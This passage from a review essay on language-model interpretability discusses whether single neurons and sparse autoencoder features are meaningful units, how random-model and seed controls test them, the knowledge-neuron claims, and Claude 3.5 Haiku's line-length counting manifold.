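A neuron that doesn't recur in another training run may still be important, since the other run may divide the same computation differently among its neurons. The models' outputs may also differ. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models trained with different seeds first converge and then diverge, and that only those of larger models later converge again. Some neurons in small models may therefore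 lack counterparts in other runs because the models learned different things.

### Are single neurons the right units?

Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most purposes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already reported that early layers represent many features with combinations of neurons, but that middle layers seem to have neurons dedicated to broader properties of the context. Many researchers moved on to sparse autoencoders, which are trained to split a model's activity into a larger set of rarely active features.

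The case for neurons became stronger in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They compared pairs of sentences such as "The parents …" and "The parent …". They measured each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly that activity affects the choice between singular and plural verbs.

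They then kept the most important neurons and fixed all the others at their average activity. With about 200 neurons, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as the intact model did. Fixing those 200 instead removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits built from autoencoder features were similar in size. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they used the layer's outputs, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

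Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat-trained version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked 23 with especially meaningful labels, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer as expected. But the researchers picked the neurons for their labels and chose the strength of each intervention from a range, so this example alone is weak evidence.

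They then ran a better test, scaling the activity of the most important "say a capital" neuron in 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, scaling this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but they used swaps rather than scaling and tested an older model.

Other functions depend on small groups of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were repeatedly important together. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial".

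The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. Across thousands of prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random ones usually changed almost nothing. Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that matter for a large share of all prompts, gave a median of only 0.053.

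Removing one of the six does almost no damage, because the others do the same job. Someone who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none mattered. The striped units in Schøyen's network likewise mattered as a group.

Groups like this explain only a minority of what the model does. Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. Some of the other prompts may depend on groups their search missed, and others on activity spread over too many neurons for such groups to exist. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) also found that the same neurons contribute to several features, so a neuron doesn't have a single meaning even if it belongs to a well-tested group.

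Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, so neurons and learned features are often less distinct than they seem. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58 to 83% of feature activations, and they were more likely than other features to recur when the researchers retrained a transcoder. But single neurons failed to pick out many specific concepts. For two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

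Design choices partly determine how readable neurons are. In Gemma 4 26B, which divides its MLP neurons into groups and uses only some of the groups for each token, the best neuron matched the phrase 20% of the time. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Their neurons often match natural concepts, though the models are somewhat less capable. A reply, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives evidence that the method used to extract circuits from these models can produce ones that are easy to read but don't reflect how the model works.

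## Sparse autoencoder features: random models, random seeds and built-in assumptions

If a language model stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, researchers need a tool that finds the patterns. The most popular one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress and rebuild the activity of one layer while the language model itself stays fixed. For each token, the autoencoder receives the layer's activity as a list of numbers *x* and computes

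$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, turns *x* into a much longer list *f(x)* in which almost every entry is zero. The second step, the decoder, uses the few nonzero entries to rebuild *x*. Each entry of *f(x)* is the activity of one feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In the simplest version, training minimises

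$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity term, which penalises activity. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activities, without making the code sparser. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the *k* most active features for each token.

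A sparse autoencoder can have far more features than its layer has neurons or dimensions. One for Gemma 2 2B, for example, may have 73,728 features for 2,304 dimensions. Many researchers hoped that a large enough set of features would list the concepts the model itself uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. With a canonical set, researchers could in principle check whether a model has any feature for lying.

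### Readable features in models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random copies of them. In some copies, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and spread of each weight matrix. In others, they randomized everything except the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. They also used the models as they were before training.

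A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in an excerpt were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word never had the same representation twice. The scores for this control were close to chance.

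The control result may have arisen because a random network still receives the same input whenever the word "small" appears, and its layers preserve much of that regularity. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture of patterns, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists which patterns are present. A layer that multiplies the input by a random matrix *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, a mixture of different patterns with the same sparse *z*. The autoencoder can therefore find features that track the text. In the random models, one such feature was active on "small" and another on "tasks". Place-like units in untrained image networks have a similar origin.

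This is also the best defence of the tool, because the features describe real structure, even though that structure comes from the text. Heap and colleagues don't claim that trained models contain nothing more. When they measured how many different tokens activated each feature, the number grew with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Some features of the trained 6.9-billion-weight model were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, which was not typical of the random versions. The average label score hides this difference, so counting such features in trained and random models would be better evidence of what training added.

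The result may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In text, a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to any rare input.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

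Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the tool. In one baseline, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned when to use them. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder could change. In the third, the partly frozen decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two perpendicular ones.)

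The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B where Korznikov and colleagues report them. In the editing test, they copied feature activity from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
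|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Accuracy of the best single feature for a concept | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders on all these measures. This roughly holds for the partly frozen decoder, but that baseline allows a lot of learning. A direction of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a component of 0.6 along any other direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large learned contribution. The encoder is also trained without restriction.

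The two fully frozen baselines are more convincing controls. They did clearly worse than the trained autoencoder at reconstruction and editing, but scored about the same in the search for the single feature that best matches a concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, just as some smoothed noise maps look like grids.

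They also created artificial data from a known list of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none but still explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other designs 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

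The second result is less strange than it sounds, because the most common 9% of features in that version of the data account for nearly 60% of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild much of the data while missing most of the features. The first result does not have this explanation, and it shows directly that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. But TopK's near-perfect score on the same data shows that recovery is possible. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

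### What a null model can rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions.

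The paper includes a similar example from a BERT model with random weights. Several components of its activity correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive, though correcting for the number of tests should remove these weak correlations. A simple classifier trained on the same activity also predicted the sentiment better than chance. The correction doesn't address this result, because a random network's activity still carries information about the words in the review. The classifier can extract the sentiment from that information, so its success doesn't show that BERT learned to compute sentiment.

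*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends testing findings against null models, versions of the system that lack the mechanism in question. The right null model depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether the text and the architecture are enough to produce a result. Randomising a single block can test whether the result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained model can show when in training the result appears. A finding can be significant against one null model but not another, just as shuffled fields and smoothed noise gave different answers for grid scores. A small number of random versions is often enough. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is below 0.05.

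One objection is that researchers need better methods, not more statistics. The paper argues that many proposed improvements, such as random baselines, are already statistical remedies, which researchers have introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. It also describes null models as a low bar. A more fundamental problem is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. An autoencoder's features might outperform every random baseline and still be only one of many equally good sets.

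### The same model with different seeds

A direct way to look for such alternatives is to retrain the autoencoder with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for one layer of Pythia 160M, using 32,768 features and the same text in the same order. They paired the two autoencoders' features one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

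Only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were. With nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features had good labels, so a readable feature can depend on the seed. For example, one feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10.

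Even 30% is far more than chance would produce, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, confirmed this by randomly rotating one autoencoder's directions before matching, after which no pair reached the threshold. Without the rotation, matched features were also active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches. So some features do recur, as some neurons do across training runs of GPT-2.

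How many features recur across seeds depends heavily on the researcher's settings. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia 70M with three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. The layer has 512 dimensions, so a limit of 256 active features probably constrains the solution very little. Most features in the 256-feature version were rarely or never active, but even among the others only about 16% were stable. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap between seeds with more active features or a larger autoencoder, and more overlap with the older penalty-based designs than with TopK.

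Agreement also rises with training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, 2% of features strictly matched the reference's after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that feature directions stay near their random starting values after the loss has levelled off. If this is common, some of the disagreement between seeds may come from where each feature started.

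Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. This average is much higher than the overlap Paulo and Belrose reported, but the two studies used different models, layers and numbers of features, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

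They then removed features from the reconstruction to see which mattered. Removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable features are active less often. The labels of unstable features also tended to describe surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features.

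The unstable features' directions varied from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the space of possible activity, so the features were not just noise. Suppose three concepts vary together in a three-dimensional space. One autoencoder's directions might be the three edges of a cube, while another's include the cube's diagonal. The diagonal has a similarity of only 0.58 to each edge, so it matches none of them, although both autoencoders describe the same space. In such cases, a claim about the whole space is better supported than a claim about any one feature in it.

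### Useful without being unique

Training a larger autoencoder to find the remaining features does not solve the problem. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder, such as one active on the phrase "make sure", usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller sets were incomplete.

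The features in the larger sets weren't indivisible either. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 features, to express each direction as a combination of a few simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words that begin with a capital E. Each feature had four active parts on average, and the parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, but the test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features.

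The sparsity term helps explain why such compounds form. If the data consist of three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder can describe every coloured shape using six features with two active at a time, or nine features with one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each with activity 1, the penalty is based on their total activity of 2. A single "blue square" direction of length one needs an activity of only √2, or about 1.41, for the same result. A large autoencoder can therefore reduce its loss by learning "blue square", even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

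Neither group concludes that researchers should abandon the tool. Paulo and Belrose call the features "a pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activity, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and picking whichever suits the task. This approach works well for detecting a topic or changing a behaviour, because researchers can test the result directly and a different set of features might work just as well. It does not help someone who wants a complete list of features, because if a search for a deception feature finds nothing, another seed or a larger autoencoder might still find one.

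### Designs that look for concepts of a particular shape

Changing an autoencoder's seed or size will not reveal a concept that its design cannot represent with a single feature. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which concepts each design can isolate. In the basic ReLU design, a feature is active when its weighted input exceeds a threshold, so its active region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The feature can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each feature, has the same limitation. TopK can form more flexible boundaries, but it uses the same number of active features for every token, which carries the implicit assumption that all concepts need equally many dimensions.

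Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption on artificial clusters of points in a plane. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a feature is active on every point in a cluster and on no others. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had features with perfect scores for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest. Their features never scored above 0.5 for a cluster near the centre that no line could separate. A feature scores 0.5 if, for example, it is active on the whole cluster and on twice as many other points.

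To test TopK's assumption, they created five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a *k* that suited the cluster with the fewest dimensions was too low for the others.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose features respond to how close a point is to a learned centre. It had a perfect score on both clusters in the first test and adapted to the different dimensions in the second. But they built SpaDE to handle these two properties, so its success on this data was expected. They acknowledge that SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and they don't present it as the best design for every purpose.

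A two-dimensional example also exaggerates the problem, because in thousands of dimensions there are many more ways to separate one cluster from the rest with a flat boundary. Hindupur and colleagues found similar differences between autoencoder designs in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in a vision model. These results are better evidence than the clusters, but they don't show how many concepts a large language model stores in forms that the usual designs miss.

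In some language models, the days of the week lie on a circle, so no single direction represents them all. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), an autoencoder that treats concepts as directions can capture such a shape only with a group of features that together span the space that contains it. A researcher who labels those features individually could easily miss the circle, much as someone studying striped units one at a time could miss the ring they form together.

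These assumptions resemble the centre-surround target in the grid-cell experiments, because in both cases researchers make a choice that favours the pattern they later report. For example, using a ReLU autoencoder makes researchers more likely to find concepts that a flat boundary can separate.

But the target code shaped the network itself, and any lattices that formed were really in its activity. An autoencoder's design affects only the tool used to study the language model, so switching from ReLU to TopK changes the reported features but not the model's computation. This makes the assumption easier to test, because researchers can apply several designs to the same model and see which findings hold. It also makes a negative result harder to interpret. If no unit in a network has a lattice, the network has no grid-like units, but if an autoencoder has no feature for a concept, the model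 may still represent that concept in a form the autoencoder could not isolate.

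## From a unit's tuning to its function: knowledge neurons and a line-length task

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made an influential early attempt to show that a language model uses particular neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, they looked for the neurons that BERT relies on when it fills in a fact, such as the capital of Ireland, and called them knowledge neurons.

### About four neurons per fact

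The researchers gave BERT sentences with a blank at the answer and scored each of its 36,864 MLP neurons. Let $\bar w$ be a neuron's normal activity on a sentence, and let *P(w)* be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes the neuron's activity at *w*. The score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

The integral adds up the small changes in probability as the neuron's activity rises from zero to its normal level. Only one neuron changes, so the total is $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability lost by silencing that neuron alone.

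Dai and colleagues worded each fact in several ways and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of the wordings. They adjusted the cut-off until each relation, such as "capital of", had an average of two to five neurons per fact. The final average was 4.13. The procedure largely determined this small number, so it isn't evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

Silencing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. But the score had already selected neurons whose silencing lowers the probability, so we should expect a drop. The 29% is also a relative change, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the correct answer might still be BERT's first choice.

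Other tests were less circular. A fact's neurons had an average activity of 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both of its parts, such as Ireland and Dublin, compared with 0.019 on texts chosen only for mentioning the first part. For each of four relations, including place of birth, the researchers deleted the output weights of the 20 neurons that recurred most often. BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by 37 to 141% on that relation and by 1 to 10% on the others.

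They then tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from the neurons' output weights and adding eight times the new answer's vector. This made the new answer BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, while editing random neurons never did. But a random neuron may be almost inactive on the sentence, in which case editing its output weights does nothing. The edit also writes the new answer into the neuron's output weights, so its success shows that the neuron is active on the sentence, but not that the old answer was stored there.

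### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammatical agreement between determiners and nouns. In a sentence like "Carl cures those horses", BERT has to predict "those" rather than "that". They found one neuron for plural determiners and another for singular ones, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts.

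Silencing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. It also suppressed "scattered", which often precedes a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

Silencing the neurons had little effect on BERT's choices, changing the preferred word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, the paper cites tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

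Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a later method that rewrites MLP weights to change a fact. ROME nearly always changed the answer to the edited prompt, but the change did not spread to closely related prompts. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They therefore say that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

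Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". A model could store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link back, so editing one wouldn't change the other. The failed edits show that ROME changes something narrow, but they don't show that the weights hold nothing factual. Part of the original claim still stands: a few neurons in BERT's upper layers raise the probability of particular answers, and some do the same for grammatical forms. This is evidence that those neurons have a modest function, but it doesn't show that the fact is stored in them.

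### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of a line

Wes Gurnee, who had earlier searched GPT-2 for universal neurons, worked on a more complete case at Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". That word doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only a list of tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains.

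The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then searched ten million features, learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, for ones whose activity depended on the number of characters since the last line break. Ten features had smooth tuning. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened further along the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features with place cells, because each covers one stretch of the line much as a place cell covers one part of a room. Feature sets of three different sizes gave very similar ranges, although some features split according to the width of the text.

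The features are also points along a curve. The researchers averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. The averages trace a twisting curve in those dimensions, and the activity moves smoothly between neighbouring features.

The curve also ripples. Nearby counts have similar activity patterns, counts somewhat further apart have opposed ones, and counts further apart still have slightly similar ones again. This follows from packing many ordered values into a few dimensions, because the best compression is built from waves, as in Sorscher's theory. The ripples are therefore evidence of compression, and similar ones appear for colours and dates.

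A curve makes it easier to compare the count with the width of the text. The comparison takes place in attention heads, the parts of a model that let one token draw on earlier ones. A head computes a match between the current token and each earlier token, and takes information mainly from the best matches. In this model, the token for a line break carries the width of the line it ended. Suppose, as a simplification, that the curve is a circle, with count *i* at the angle 2π*i*/*T* and width *k* at 2π*k*/*T*. A head that turns one circle by a fixed amount computes the match

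$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(k-i-\delta)}{T}\right)$$

which is greatest when *k* − *i* = δ. If δ is 5, the head responds most at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 75 of an 80-character line. If the model stored both numbers along a straight line, the match would be their product, which has no such peak.

The real heads do something similar. Before one of these heads transforms them, the patterns for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the similarity is close to 1 for a count slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure. A single head responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish them. Later layers combine the number of remaining characters with the length of the expected next word.

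### Testing the count by changing it

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the few dimensions that represent the count from one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. As a control, they removed the same number of random dimensions, but this is a fairly weak test because random dimensions usually carry little of the model's activity. The small effect on other tokens is better evidence that the removal did not simply damage the model.

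They then changed the count instead of deleting it. On the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activity for the true count and added the average for another:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Varying *c* changed whether the model predicted a line break, and changing only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect. This is stronger evidence than removing the activity would provide, because it tests what the activity represents as well as whether it matters. A similar pair of tests confirmed the role of the number of characters remaining.

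Another test changed only the text. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. The researchers predicted that inserting "@@" into the example would disturb the count, and it did. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. The probability of a line break was 0.79 without an insertion. Most pairs lowered it moderately, but a few, mostly from code, lowered it a great deal. The pairs the heads attended to most tended to have the largest effects.

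These results are good evidence that the six-dimensional space has a function, but not that any one of the ten features is necessary, because the interventions changed the space as a whole. The results also come from one model and one task, and much of the fine-grained testing relied on the "aluminum" sentence. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model estimates the width from several earlier lines, or how it handles documents whose width changes or words made of several tokens.

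T-Tech's replication in open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), supports the description but did not test function. Several models had features tuned to a stretch of the line, and automatic labels often missed this role. It also shows that tuning and performance can be only loosely related. The researchers trained a linear decoder to read the position in the line from each model's activity, and measured how much of the variation in position it explained (R², where 1 is perfect).

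| Model | Best R² for position | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.744 | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.724 | 63.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.868 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.852 | 62.5% |

The two Pythia models represent position in the line about equally clearly, but the larger one is far better at breaking lines, so a clear representation of position is evidently not enough to do the task well.

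Testing a model during training is another way to separate tuning from function. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small model to break lines at one fixed width and repeated the removal of the count's dimensions at different stages. The removal had no effect early on but did increasing damage as the curve formed, which happened at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

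### When a unit in use looks idle

When a unit is removed, other units can make up for much of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of factual recall, removals in the middle layers lowered the answer's score, and changes in later parts of the model restored about 70% of the drop. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation in several models, though it was imperfect and noisy.

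The name "self-repair" suggests that backup units switch on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of them were active all along and were opposing the unit that the experimenter removed. They studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these main neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later unit *r* closely followed a straight line:

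$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

A unit with own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5 normally contributes −2.0, which works against the correct verdict. When the experimenter removes the main signal, the unit contributes only −0.5. If the main neuron had been adding 4 points, the measured loss would be 2.5, because the unit's negative contribution shrinks by 1.5 points at the same time. The main neuron therefore looks less important than it is, even though no other unit has switched on.

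Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common among other units.

Compensation also affects how we should interpret the results on knowledge neurons. According to *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023), separate sets of neurons can support the same fact, and the model needs at least one set to be active, so silencing a single set might leave the answer unchanged. The 5.2% in Niu's experiment therefore shows that the plural and singular neurons are rarely decisive on their own, but the model may still use them. The obvious remedy is to remove groups of units together, as it was for the six "an" neurons in Llama.

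The effect of deleting an autoencoder feature can depend on which autoencoder is used. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the word's score in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. But with one family of autoencoders, the word returned to within a factor of two of its former rank 96 to 98% of the time. Features from two other families did not show this redundancy, and the difference persisted when they compared features for the same words in the same language model.

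### When an unrelated unit looks essential

Removing a unit can also do damage unrelated to its supposed role. For example, a neuron's activity might be close to 5 on every text, and later layers might have come to depend on it as a fixed offset. Setting that activity to zero may ruin the model's answers about capital cities, and someone who tested only capitals might call the unit a capital-city neuron. Setting the activity to its average, 5, would reveal the mistake, because almost nothing would change.

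A neuron's average activity may be a value that never occurs in normal use. If a neuron is always at either 0 or 10, for example, its average could be 5. Experimenters can instead insert the neuron's activity from another text, which is at least a value the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues point out that using zero, the average or a borrowed value changes the neuron's activity by different amounts, so results from the three methods aren't directly comparable.

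Random units are a useful control only if the intervention changes them about as much as it changes the units being tested, and silencing a unit that was already near zero changes very little. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used a better-matched control. Adding a "language direction" to a Qwen model's activity turned its English output into text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, while adding a random direction of the same length gave 2.7%. Removing the language direction from a late layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%. A model's output after a removal partly reflects its defaults, and the paper interprets this drop as a fallback to English rather than as proof that the model needs the direction to represent a language.

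Even a random direction of the right size can be too weak a control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that feature directions damaged unrelated tasks in three models, while random directions that distorted the activity equally did not. An intervention can therefore have a larger effect than the random control and still cause general damage. Directions for unrelated features would be a fairer comparison, and tests on unrelated tasks would measure the damage directly.

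Comparing many facts can expose the same error. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found that Dai's scoring method picked largely the same neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer for 20 different prompts. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, so they can hardly store one fact each. Silencing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points. Silencing a single neuron with a high positive score should lower that probability, so either the neurons interact or the ranking included negative scores. Balogh tested one layer of one model and leaves open whether the result applies to BERT. It may not, because Dai found that facts from different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average.

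### One neuron for one person

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) used several of these controls in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, a study of facts about people and places. They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person or place whatever the question about them. For each of 200 well-known names, they picked the neuron whose activity was highest and most consistent across different prompts. They selected neurons by tuning and tested them by intervention, which avoids the circularity in Dai's experiment.

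The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying the activity of its Obama neuron by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. Yona and colleagues call this evidence of necessity, but multiplying by −3 is a much stronger intervention than silencing. It reverses the neuron's effect, so it could prevent recall even if the model could still recall the facts with the neuron silenced.

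The reverse experiment is more convincing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average activity of many names, and then activated the named entity's cell. They used only questions that the model could answer when the name was present. A correct answer appeared among the top five predictions in 63.3% of 109 cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell and 1.8% when they activated none. The other entity's cell is a good control because it is the same type of neuron and differs mainly in which entity it responds to.

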